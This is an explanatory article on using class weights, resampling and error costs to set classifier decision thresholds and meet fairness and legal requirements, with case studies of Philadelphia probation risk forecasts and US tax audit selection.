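# Using class weights and error costs to make classifiers meet legal and fairness requirements

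## How weights and costs change what a classifier decides

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into categories by comparing them with past examples. Tax agencies use classifiers to choose returns for audit, banks use them to screen loan applicants, and hospitals use them to find patients at risk. Most classifiers first compute a score from a person's records, which estimates the probability of some outcome (a default, a relapse, an unpaid tax bill). A rule then turns the score into a yes or a no. Before the model is used, a training algorithm adjusts it to make its errors on the past examples as small as it can, as measured by a formula called the loss.

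The ordinary loss counts every example equally, and accuracy, the most familiar measure of success, is the share of cases the model gets right. A law or an ethical rule may require something else. An agency may hold that a missed case does far more harm than an unnecessary check, or a statute may limit how much decisions can differ between men and women. Many of the methods for building such requirements into training come from research on class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other and researchers wanted classifiers that would find the rare cases at all. They made some training examples count more in the loss (reweighting), duplicated or deleted examples (resampling), or gave the two kinds of error unequal costs.

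### What accuracy hides when an outcome is rare

Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have the outcome, so the base rate, the share of the population that has it, is 1 percent. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is right 9,900 times, or 99 percent accurate, but it identifies none of the 100 people with the outcome. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same rule would be 50 percent accurate if half the population had the outcome. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of resampling methods, describes a mammography dataset on which a decision tree reached about 97 percent accuracy, while a rule that always chose the common class reached 97.68 percent.

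A confusion matrix separates the errors that accuracy lumps together. Here is one for an imaginary model that flags 500 of the 10,000 people:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Does not have it | 440 (false positives) | 9,460 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, here 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 440 out of 9,900, or 4.4 percent. (Medical papers usually report the complements, sensitivity and specificity, which are 60 and 95.6 percent here.) The model's accuracy is 95.2 percent, which is lower than the 99 percent accuracy of the model that finds no cases, even though this one finds most of them.

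### From error costs to a decision threshold

Whether it really is worse depends on what the errors cost. Write c_FN for the cost of a false negative and c_FP for the cost of a false positive, and take a person whose probability of having the outcome is p. Leaving this person alone costs c_FN if the outcome is there, which on average comes to p × c_FN. Flagging the person costs c_FP if the outcome is absent, on average (1 − p) × c_FP. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

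p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

and this rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which classing a case as positive has the lower expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it in this form and credits the reasoning to *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), still the standard reference. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50 percent if both errors are equally bad, 1/11 (9.1 percent) if a false negative is 10 times as bad as a false positive, and 1/21 (4.8 percent) if it is 20 times as bad. Someone with a 6 percent probability is therefore not flagged at a ratio of 10, where the expected cost is 0.60 for leaving the person alone and 0.94 for flagging, but is flagged at a ratio of 20, where the expected costs are 1.20 and 0.94. In both cases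 the person most likely does not have the outcome. Elkan's own example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

A threshold also implies how bad each error is relative to the other. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues note that a doctor who treats everyone above a 10 percent risk accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. An agency that leaves its software's threshold at 50 percent is likewise treating the two errors as equally bad, whether or not anyone there has discussed it.

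Correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. The formula still holds if c_FP and c_FN each stand for the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one for the same person. These costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan gives the example of a well-known German credit dataset whose published costs are 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for accepting a bad one and 0 otherwise. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether the applicant is good or bad, so the two entries for a refusal should be equal. The mistake doesn't change the threshold here, but it distorts the totals. Elkan calculates that the bank's assets differ by 8 units between two sets of four customers, while the published costs differ by 6. Costs may also vary from case to case, as when the loss from a fraud is the size of the payment, and each case then has its own threshold.

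### Three routes to the same decision

The direct way to act on a cost ratio is to train an ordinary model and move the threshold. A developer can also leave the threshold at 50 percent and change the training instead, and the algebra shows why this should lead to the same place. Give every positive example a weight of w and every negative example a weight of 1. Among people who share the same characteristics and have a true probability q of the outcome, the score that minimises the weighted loss is then

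wq / (wq + 1 − q).

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. The weight multiplies these odds by w, so the weighted score reaches 50 percent when q equals 1/(1 + w). If w is set to the cost ratio, this value of q is the cost-minimising threshold.

Resampling does the same with whole examples. Practitioners had long rebalanced their data by feel when Elkan published the general formula. If a learning method decides at a threshold t₀ and the costs call for a threshold t, the number of negative examples should be multiplied by

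(t / (1 − t)) × ((1 − t₀) / t₀).

With the usual t₀ of 50 percent, the second factor is 1, and for a cost ratio of 20 the first is 1/20. The developer either keeps a random one in twenty of the negatives or gives each negative a weight of 1/20. Multiplying the positives by the inverse, 20, has the same effect. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a software package for the language R, states the rule in this second form and gives a credit example in which the weight is 5. The arithmetic for the population of 10,000 follows.

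| Cost ratio | Threshold on the true probability | Weight on each positive | Negatives kept, of 9,900 | Positives in the resampled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 | 990 | 9.2% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 20 | 495 | 16.8% |
| 99 | 1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The last row describes a very common practice. Many developers routinely balance the classes half and half, thinking of it as a repair to the data. At a base rate of 1 percent, a model trained on balanced data with a decision threshold of 50 percent behaves as if a missed case were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, observe that a weight of 99 can come either from a judgement about harm or from a wish to even out the classes. The training works the same way in both cases, so the model makes the same decisions.

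It is also a mistake to apply the correction twice. A developer who weights the positives by 20 and also lowers the threshold to 4.8 percent flags everyone whose true odds exceed 1 in 400, which is the right policy for a cost ratio of 400 rather than 20.

### Converting a score to another base rate

Weights and resampling have a side effect: the scores stop being probabilities. A model that trained on half-and-half data has in effect learned about an imaginary population in which half of all people have the outcome. Elkan proves a formula for moving a score from one base rate to another. In odds, with b₁ for the base rate behind the score and b₂ for the base rate where the model will work, it reads

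new odds = old odds × (b₂ / (1 − b₂)) ÷ (b₁ / (1 − b₁)).

If a model trained on balanced data gives a person a score of 60 percent, the old odds are 1.5 and the balanced base rate contributes a factor of 1. With a real base rate of 1 percent, the new odds are 1.5 × 1/99, or about 0.015, so the person's probability is about 1.5 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same correction from Bayes' theorem for any number of classes. The correction multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

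The derivation assumes that people with the outcome look the same in both populations, as do people without it, and that only their proportions differ. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider this reasonable for many diagnoses, because a disease produces much the same signs everywhere and only its frequency varies. The assumption is less safe when the outcome itself starts to look different. If tax evaders switch to a new scheme, for example, adjusting the base rate will not bring an old model up to date.

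### How well the equivalence holds

All of this is exact only for a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and trained on enough data to learn them. A model that is too simple will get some probabilities wrong, and the weights then also influence which ones, so results on real data matter.

The clearest test comes from van den Goorbergh and colleagues, who predicted ovarian cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours, a fifth of them malignant. Logistic regression on the original data, with a threshold of 50 percent, missed 69 percent of the malignancies in the test set and raised false alarms for 4 percent of the benign cases. The researchers then tried lowering the threshold to 19.2 percent, the base rate in the training data, and, separately, three kinds of resampling to equal classes. All four methods gave a false negative rate of 25 to 31 percent and a false positive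 rate of 22 to 26 percent. Ranking barely changed. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, stayed at 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. But resampling made the predicted probabilities far too high, by 1.32 to 1.50 on the log-odds scale. Elkan's formula gives 1.44 for these data (the logarithm of the ratio of 2,177 benign to 518 malignant cases), which is within that range.

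Others have found much the same. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, reports that resampling, moving the threshold and changing the costs produced classifiers on a single ROC curve, which shows the available trade-offs between the two error rates. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. None of the three resampling methods they tried systematically improved ranking, and the predicted probabilities generally got worse. Intharah and colleagues compared a tuned threshold with SMOTE, which creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. With two strong learning methods, the tuned threshold did better on a combined measure of the two error rates.

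Weighting or resampling the training data is not always equivalent to moving the threshold, which matters to anyone who hopes to implement a rule through training alone. Weaker learning methods can gain from resampling. In a benchmark by Kovács that Intharah and colleagues summarise, SMOTE raised the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881, and moving a threshold cannot change AUC. In other methods, the weights have hardly any effect. Elkan shows that one criterion for growing decision trees gives the same tree whatever the class proportions, and argues that the other common criteria react only slightly. He advised training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards. Large neural networks can also depart from the equivalence. On chest X-rays, Autor and colleagues got better results by adjusting the scores after training than by weighting pneumonia 99 to 1 during it,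 even when they judged both by the weighted loss.

On this evidence, moving the threshold is the better default for a simple cost ratio. It doesn't change the classifier's probabilities, and the model doesn't need retraining if an official revises the costs. If the probabilities are unreliable, a developer can try many thresholds on held-out cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

### From classes to groups

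The same algebra works when weights depend on group as well as class. Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, argue that the scarcity of a group in the data and the scarcity of an outcome are versions of one problem. With two groups and two outcomes, there are four combinations, and each can have its own weight. Kamiran-Calders weights, for instance, make group and outcome statistically independent in the training data.

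Under the formula above, such weights multiply the odds at any combination of characteristics by the average weight of the positives there divided by the average weight of the negatives. Suppose positives in group B have a weight of 3 and everyone else has a weight of 1. If group membership is one of the model's inputs, the threshold is in effect 25 percent for B and still 50 percent for A. If it isn't, the weight also affects group A. For example, if half the positives with a given profile belong to B, the average weight of those positives is 2, and everyone with that profile faces a threshold of 33 percent, whichever group they are in. If everyone in group B has a weight of 3, positives and negatives alike, the weights cancel out when group membership is an input. They then affect only which group a too-simple model fits more closely.

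Costs alone do not justify separate thresholds for different groups. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (2021) extends Elkan's proof to subgroups of examples and finds the same optimal threshold in each, because the subgroup's base rate cancels out of the calculation. Separate thresholds need to be justified by greater harm from errors in one group or by a rule that requires the groups' results to match.

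### Three fairness criteria on one table

Rules of the second kind need a definition of "match". Researchers have proposed many, and three come up often. We can compare these three using two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people and a model that gives each person a score of either 10 or 60 percent and flags anyone above 50 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 percent | 800 people, 80 with the outcome | 600 people, 60 with the outcome |
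| Score of 60 percent (flagged) | 200 people, 120 with the outcome | 400 people, 240 with the outcome |
| Base rate | 20% | 30% |
| Share flagged | 20% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 23% |

Demographic parity means that every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2024) write it in *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* as P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and S is the group. The model does not meet this condition, because it gives positive predictions to 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other.

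Equalized odds, or equal error rates, means that every group has the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate. The model also fails this requirement, because it misses people in group A twice as often as people in group B, and wrongly flags people in group B more than twice as often as people in group A.

Calibration means that the scores can be read as probabilities, so that among people with a score of s, a share s has the outcome. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. For example, among people with a score of 60 percent, 120 out of 200 in group A and 240 out of 400 in group B have the outcome.

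Fixing one of these failures does not fix the other. The agency could reach demographic parity by flagging only a random half of the high scorers in B. It would then flag 20 percent of each group, but the false negative rate in B would rise from 20 to 60 percent, above A's 40. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a model cannot have both calibrated scores and equal error rates except in degenerate cases. The table includes one such case, a cost ratio of 10, where the threshold falls to 9.1 percent and the model flags all 2,000 people. This makes the flagging and error rates equal across groups, but it also makes the model useless.

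### The legal terms

Lawyers in the United States use different terms, which do not correspond exactly to these criteria. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex whose use in decisions is restricted by law. A lender who requires a higher score from women than from men is a clear example. Deleting the attribute from the inputs prevents a classifier from using it directly, but Kheya and colleagues note that other inputs can carry the same information.

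A neutral rule has a disparate impact when it falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. Employment cases have traditionally followed three steps, which Knappenberger (2026) describes in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* for Courthouse News Service. The worker first shows that a specific policy causes a significant disparity. The employer then shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

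The adverse impact ratio measures disparity by dividing one group's rate of favourable decisions by that of the most favoured group. Under the four-fifths benchmark, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The standing of US guidance on disparate impact is uncertain, however, because the federal employment agency is close to withdrawing its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If a flag in the table above leads to an investigation, the favourable decision is not being flagged, and the ratio is 60 percent divided by 80 percent, or 0.75. If a flag leads to a job interview, group A is the disadvantaged group, and the ratio is 20 percent divided by 40 percent, or 0.5.

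### How a good score can miss the requirement

A model can do well on its metric and still fail the requirement it is supposed to meet, most simply because the metric ignores unequal costs. Compare the imaginary model, which has 40 false negatives and 440 false positives, with a rule that flags nobody and misses 100 people. If both errors cost 1, the model's total cost is 480 and the rule's is 100, so the rule is better, as its accuracy suggests. If a false negative costs 20 times as much as a false positive, the totals are 1,240 and 2,000, and the model is better. The model becomes the better choice above a cost ratio of about 7.3, but accuracy doesn't reflect this change. Neither does the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks cases and stays the same if the probabilities are inflated without changing that ranking.

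Averaging over groups hides another kind of failure. In the two-group table, the model misses 140 of the 500 people with the outcome, a false negative rate of 28 percent. Neither group's own rate is 28 percent, and a developer who reported only the average could lower it by improving results for B alone.

A metric also depends on the data used to compute it. On balanced data, the first model's accuracy would be 78 percent instead of 95.2, with no change in either error rate, and 93 percent of the people it flagged would have the outcome. In the real population, where the base rate is 1 percent, that share is 12 percent. This difference matters a great deal to an agency that must justify each investigation.

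Wrong labels are harder to detect, because the test data usually contain the same errors. Dablain and colleagues say that they assume the labels in their data are correct and unbiased, and most researchers who work on weights assume this without saying so. Suppose the records miss one in three of the true cases in group B, at random. The records then show 160 cases among B's 400 high scorers, instead of the true 240. A model that correctly gave these people scores of 60 percent would look badly overconfident, and a careful developer who recalibrated it against the records would lower those scores to 40 percent. With the threshold still at 50 percent, the model would no longer flag anyone in group B.

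## Philadelphia probation forecasts: officials set the relative cost of errors

In the mid-2000s Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervised about 50,000 people. An officer typically had 150 to 200 cases, and most people simply reported once a month. In 2006 the department's clients made up over 22 percent of the people arrested for murder in the city and 16 percent of the murder victims. The department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to identify the few most dangerous people, so that a special unit could give them closer supervision and more services. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes how officials set a ratio for how much worse one type of error was than the other, and how the researchers tried to build that ratio into the model's training.

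### From a judgement about harm to a forecast

The researchers took more than 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004 and checked whether each person was charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. The predictors came only from information intake staff already had, such as age, sex, race, criminal record and facts about the neighbourhood. The researchers drew 30,000 cases at random for training and kept the rest for testing. The training cases included 322 positives, a base rate of 1.1 percent.

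Charges are imperfect labels. Berk and colleagues estimate that fewer than half of the city's murders lead to an arrest, so some people labeled as negatives had probably killed or tried to kill someone. The researchers still preferred charges to convictions because many prosecutions collapse when frightened witnesses fail to appear.

An ordinary logistic regression flagged two of the 30,000 people and was right about one. It missed the other 321 positives, or 99.7 percent. The researchers attributed this to the low base rate and the shape of the relationships in the data. For example, risk falls steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then levels off, which a simple regression fits badly. But the regression evidently used the usual threshold of 50 percent, and hardly anyone on probation is more likely than not to face a murder charge. Only the forecast that replaced it had unequal costs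 built in, so the comparison is little evidence of which method ranks people better.

The error costs came from several conversations with the department's officials, who considered a miss very serious. A false alarm troubled them much less, because it mainly meant extra supervision and services for someone who might well benefit from them. When the researchers pressed for a figure, the officials broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

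To apply this figure, the researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. The computer grows each tree on its own random sample of the training cases. It picks a few predictors at random, splits the sample in two on the one that best separates positives from negatives, and then splits each part again in the same way. Each final group gets the label of the majority of its cases. Each tree votes for the label of the group that a new case falls into, and the case gets the label with the most votes.

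The researchers applied the cost ratio through sampling. They drew cases separately from the positives and the negatives, rather than at random from the whole file, to control the mix that each tree learned from. Suppose a group of similar people contains 10 positives and 90 negatives. A tree that learned from all of them would label the group negative. If the sample includes all the positives but only a tenth of the negatives, the group has 10 positives and 9 negatives, and the tree labels it positive. By the resampling formula given earlier, a cost ratio of 10 would require about 2,970 negatives alongside the 322 positives. In practice, the researchers adjusted the sizes of the two samples by trial and error until the balance of errors looked right.

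The forest's results below come from classifying each case using only trees that were not trained on it. The regression's results come from the same cases the researchers fitted it to, so they look slightly better than they would on new cases.

| 30,000 training cases | Flagging nobody | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 1 | 137 |
| Misses | 322 | 321 | 185 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 | 1,764 |
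| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.9% | 93.5% |

The forest correctly flagged 43 percent of the people who were later charged. Of the 1,901 people it flagged, 7.2 percent were later charged. The researchers report an eightfold improvement over the base rate, but these figures give a little under sevenfold.

### A ratio of errors is not a ratio of costs

Berk and colleagues checked the forest against the officials' judgement by dividing the false alarms by the misses. They got 1,764 / 185, or about 9.5, which they considered very close to the target of 10. But this compares how many errors of each kind the forest made, while the officials had specified how much each kind matters relative to the other.

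If a miss costs 10 units and a false alarm costs 1, the forest's errors cost 3,614 units (1,850 for misses and 1,764 for false alarms), while flagging nobody costs 3,220. Even the regression that missed 99.7 percent of the positives has a lower total cost than the forest, at 3,211. On the test cases, the forest had 198 misses and 2,193 false alarms, which cost 4,173 units, compared with 3,450 for flagging nobody.

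Compared with flagging nobody, each hit lowers the total cost by 10 units and each false alarm raises it by 1, so a forecast reduces the total only if it produces fewer than ten false alarms per hit. The forest produced almost 13. The same conclusion follows from the decision threshold, which is 9.1 percent at a cost ratio of 10. Only 7.2 percent of the flagged people were true positives, so their average risk was below the threshold, and the least risky among them must have been further below it.

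Matching the error counts to the cost ratio makes the two kinds of error cost about the same in total (1,764 and 1,850 units here). But the combined cost is lowest at a different point, where flagging one more person would cost as much as it saves. Take 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a 12 percent probability of the outcome and 900 have an 8 percent probability. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the agency should flag only the first 100. It can then expect 88 false alarms and 72 misses, or 1.2 false alarms per miss, at a cost of 808 units. To reach 10 false alarms per miss, it would also have to flag about 367 of the lower-risk people, which would raise the cost to about 852 units. If the two probabilities were 20 and 1 percent, the same costs and threshold would produce 80 false alarms and 9 misses, or about 9 false alarms per miss.

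Legal scholars had encountered this problem long before. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many later writers concluded that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91 percent sure of guilt. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that this threshold does not necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The ratio also depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on what share of defendants are guilty. The same 91 percent standard can therefore produce any ratio of errors, even one with more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. DeKay accepts thresholds that reflect the harm of each error, but he thinks it is a mistake to seek a particular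 ratio of errors.

*Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) applies the distinction to predictions of crime, where an agency knows even less about how many of the people it assesses are dangerous. In Philadelphia, the researchers could have chosen the sampling proportions that gave the lowest total cost at the 10-to-1 ratio. Because flagging nobody was one of the options, the best setting could not have had a higher total cost than that. It would almost certainly have flagged fewer people than the model they used.

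The department may still have been right to use the forecasts. The officials' figure was rough, and they raised no objections when the researchers tried ratios from 7 to 12. If extra services did most people some good, a false alarm did little harm and the true ratio may have been well above 10. The forest has a lower weighted error than flagging nobody once the ratio reaches about 13 on the training cases and 15 on the test cases. Whether it was worth using therefore depended on a number that the officials had supplied only under pressure, and the researchers could not have discovered this with the check they chose.

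### When staffing sets the ratio

Another drawback of the homicide forecast was that it put people who went on to commit rape, robbery or serious assault in the lower-risk group. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the system that the department put into daily use in 2009. The system sorted each new case into one of three groups. High risk meant a forecast of at least one serious offence (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime) within two years, moderate risk meant only lesser offences, and low risk meant no offences at all.

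For high-risk forecasts, the department's leaders again began with a cost ratio of 10. The resulting model flagged far more people than the department could handle. After weeks of reviewing caseloads and staffing, the leaders had concluded that they could supervise at most about 15 percent of cases as high risk. Serious offences were also much more common than homicide charges, occurring in 11,580 of the 119,935 cases behind the latest model, or nearly 10 percent. A model that missed a fifth of these and raised ten false alarms per miss would flag 27 percent of all cases.

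The researchers rebuilt the model until the high-risk group was small enough. Barnes and Hyatt report a final cost ratio of about 2.6, but this figure, too, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of misses. Here are the errors of Model C, the third live model, on the cases used to build it and on older cases that none of the live models had learned from.

| High-risk forecasts, Model C | Cases from 2002–2007 | Cases from 2001 |
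|---|---|---|
| Hits | 7,112 | 472 |
| Misses | 4,468 | 878 |
| False alarms | 11,700 | 1,781 |
| Correctly not flagged | 96,655 | 11,957 |
| Share flagged | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| False negative rate | 39% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 13% |
| False alarms per miss | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| False alarms per hit | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The supposed cost ratio is 2.6 in one column and 2.0 in the other, though the model is the same and nobody had changed their mind about the harm of a missed offence. False alarms minus misses always equals the number of people flagged minus the number of actual positives, which is 7,232 in the first column. Once the department has fixed how many people it will flag, the ratio therefore depends only on the model's accuracy. A better model that flagged the same number of people but missed only 1,000 serious offenders would raise 8,232 false alarms, for a "cost ratio" of 8.2.

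The final cost ratio reflected a shortage of places for close supervision more than a decision by the department, although Nancy Ritter of the National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, wrote that the department had decided to treat misses as 2.6 times as costly as false alarms. An agency that can closely supervise only 15 percent of its cases does best to choose the people at highest risk, and any cost ratio that would justify flagging more than 15 percent produces the same list. The leaders could have kept their 10 to 1 ratio and reported how many more people they would have supervised closely with enough staff, which might have helped a city council set the department's budget.

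The model also performs worse on the older cases, from 2001. At a ratio of 2.6, the total error cost on the 2002–2007 cases is about 23,300 units with the model and about 30,100 with nobody flagged. On the 2001 cases, the model does worse than flagging nobody, with a total of about 4,060 units compared with 3,510. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the two groups of cases may differ. Repeat cases could also have inflated the 2002–2007 results. More than a third of the people in that data appear more than once, so a tree may have been trained on one of a person's cases and tested on another. At the original ratio of 10, the model beats flagging nobody on both sets.

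Some people counted as false alarms also face a new serious charge after the two-year forecast period ends. By the end of eight years, 45 percent of the people in the 2001 group whom Model C placed at high risk had faced such a charge, compared with 14 percent of those it placed at low risk.

Overall accuracy fell with each new model. Across all three risk groups, Model A correctly classified about 60.5 percent of the 2001 cases and Model C about 57.8 percent. Labeling everyone low risk would have been correct in 63.2 percent of cases. Barnes and Hyatt regard the decline as largely intentional. The leaders had learned that many high-risk forecasts concerned people already under close supervision, and that nearly half the high-risk caseload was in jail on any given day. They could therefore flag more cases and accept more false alarms.

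### Race and postcode

The homicide forecast used race as a predictor, along with the number and proportion of Black residents in a person's postcode. Race contributed little in a caseload that was about 65 percent Black. Berk and colleagues found that removing race raised forecasting error by about 2 percent, while removing age raised it by 12 percentage points. They let the city decide whether to use race, and remarked that citizens might well accept slightly worse forecasts in return for a more legitimate process.

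The department left race out of the live models but kept postcode. Its director, Charles Hoyt, says in *Black Box Justice* (Popp, 2017) that leaving out race was a difficult decision but that ordinary criminal justice data had proved accurate enough. The first two live models used average household income and house values in each postcode, so Popp's statement that the live models did away with data on wealth is not quite right. Model C dropped these census figures and used the postcode itself, with separate categories for the 29 postcodes where most of the department's clients lived. In one part of West Philadelphia, the model classed more than a quarter of new cases as high risk.

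Philadelphia's housing is segregated, and the criminologist Charles Loeffler told Popp that an address therefore reveals a good deal about a person's race, education and wealth. It is hard to tell how much this affected Black probationers because the published error tables combine all races. A table that separated them by race, like the earlier two-group example, would show whether Black probationers had a higher false positive rate.

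Richard Berk, the statistician behind the models, answers such objections by asking how many more homicides the critic would accept in exchange for dropping a useful predictor. The question is fair for age but much weaker for race, given his own estimate of how much race adds to the forecasts. He also points out that residents of a high-crime neighbourhood have an interest in who returns to live there.

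The civil rights lawyer David Rudovsky objected to using arrests as predictors, because police arrest more people where they patrol more. Berk replied that arrests predict better than convictions. But the predicted outcome is a future charge, which also depends on where the police are, so greater accuracy does not resolve Rudovsky's objection. The problem is smaller for homicide, which people usually report, than for the broader set of offences in the live models.

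### Who should choose the number

Barnes and Hyatt insist that an agency's leaders, not its statisticians, should decide the balance of errors, because the leaders have to live with the consequences. People on probation also have to live with them, but nobody seems to have consulted them. Officials may well underrate the harm of an unnecessary year of close supervision, because it would not make the news the way a murder by someone classed as low risk would.

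The answer can vary enormously depending on who is asked. Jellema recounts a survey by Scurich and John about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use as bad as 141 failures to use restraints when they were needed. The median doctor thought one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary uses. With disagreement this large, no survey will find a ratio that society as a whole accepts. Jellema discusses proposals to leave the choice to lawmakers or appeal judges, and suggests that whoever proposes a threshold should set out the costs and benefits behind it so that critics can challenge them one by one. A label such as "high risk" makes the threshold harder to challenge because it already contains a value judgement.

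Berk agrees that statisticians should not decide these trade-offs, which he and several computer scientists called matters of values, law and politics in a paper on fairness. He defends the forecasts mainly by arguing that the alternative is worse. Officers and judges already predict who is dangerous, mostly by intuition, and nobody records their error rates or knows what cost ratio they apply. A statistical model at least has an error table that people can argue about. This argument is partly persuasive, and the analysis above would be impossible without the published tables. But a table helps only if readers know what its numbers mean, and in Philadelphia a cost ratio that reflected a staffing limit was taken for a judgement about harm.

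The right ratio also depends on the decision the forecast informs. Philadelphia judges asked for the homicide forecasts to help them set bail, where a false alarm may mean jail instead of extra appointments. Jellema gives the fictional example of a sanction of up to two years in a secure treatment facility. Treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm gives a risk threshold of about 10 percent, which Jellema considers far too low for locking someone up. Berk similarly told Popp that police, judges and probation officers each need their own model because their mistakes have different consequences. His later work on a tool to predict re-arrest met resistance in Philadelphia. Generocity (2017), a local news site, reported that advocates for people leaving prison expected the tool to target Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

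### What the department gained

The clearest benefit came from supervising low-risk people less. In an experiment that began in 2007, the department randomly assigned about 1,600 people with low-risk forecasts to either the usual monthly visits or a visit every six months. Officers supervising the six-month group had 400 cases each instead of 150. Popp reports no meaningful difference in reoffending between the two groups after a year. The department then reorganised around the forecasts, and by 2012 it was handling 28 percent more cases with 15 percent fewer staff. The system was still in use in 2017.

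There is much less evidence about high-risk cases. A cost ratio of 10 assumes that a hit avoids most of the harm of a miss, which is true only if close supervision prevents the crime. The special unit gave each officer fewer than 20 people and offered therapy, health care and job training, but some clients committed new crimes before the services could begin, and other people shot two clients dead. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's 2017 policy digest, *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, notes that without an evaluation, nobody could say whether the unit reduced homicides. If it prevented only half of the killings it was meant to prevent, a miss would be roughly half as costly, relative to a hit, as the officials had supposed, and the threshold for close supervision should have been about twice as high.

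## United States tax audits: counting errors or counting dollars

A tax agency can't set one cost for every missed case, as the officials in Philadelphia did, because missing a $300 error costs the government $300 and missing a $300,000 error costs it $300,000. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes in the United States, can examine only a small fraction of returns. It closed roughly 626,000 audits of individuals in the 2022 fiscal year, 85 percent of them by mail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. Statistical models have helped the IRS choose returns since the 1970s, and which returns it chooses depends heavily on whether a model predicts the presence of an error of any size or the amount of unpaid tax.

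### Weighting each example by its own cost

Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*, showed how to train an ordinary classifier when costs differ from one example to the next. Suppose each past case has characteristics x, a correct answer y and a cost c of getting it wrong. The average cost of a classifier h is

E[c × 1(h(x) ≠ y)],

where 1(·) equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Now imagine a second population in which cases appear in proportion to their costs. The plain error rate of h in that population is the quantity above divided by the average cost, E[c]. Since E[c] is the same for every classifier, the one that makes the fewest errors in the second population has the lowest cost in the first.

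A developer can create the second population by weighting each example's loss by c. If the learning method doesn't accept weights, the developer can keep each example with probability c/M, where M is the largest cost in the data, and train on the examples kept. The single cost ratio in the earlier sections is the special case in which c takes only two values.

Let D be the unpaid tax on a return, and let g be the least an audit must bring in to be worth doing. The correct answer is "audit" if D is greater than g, and a mistake costs the difference between D and g. A well-trained classifier that weights each return by this cost chooses "audit" exactly when the expected value of D, given the person's characteristics, exceeds g. In principle, then, it chooses the same returns as a regression model that predicts D. An agency with a fixed number of audits can raise g until the classifier selects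 only that many returns.

Here are four imaginary taxpayers and an agency that can audit two of them.

| | Chance of an error | Tax owed if there is one | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | $400 | $360 |
| Ben | 80% | $1,000 | $800 |
| Cara | 50% | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Dan | 20% | $40,000 | $8,000 |

A classifier trained to find any error ranks Ann and Ben highest. Auditing them uncovers 1.7 errors and $1,160 on average. Ranking by expected dollars selects Cara and Dan instead, and auditing them uncovers an average of 0.7 errors and $11,000.

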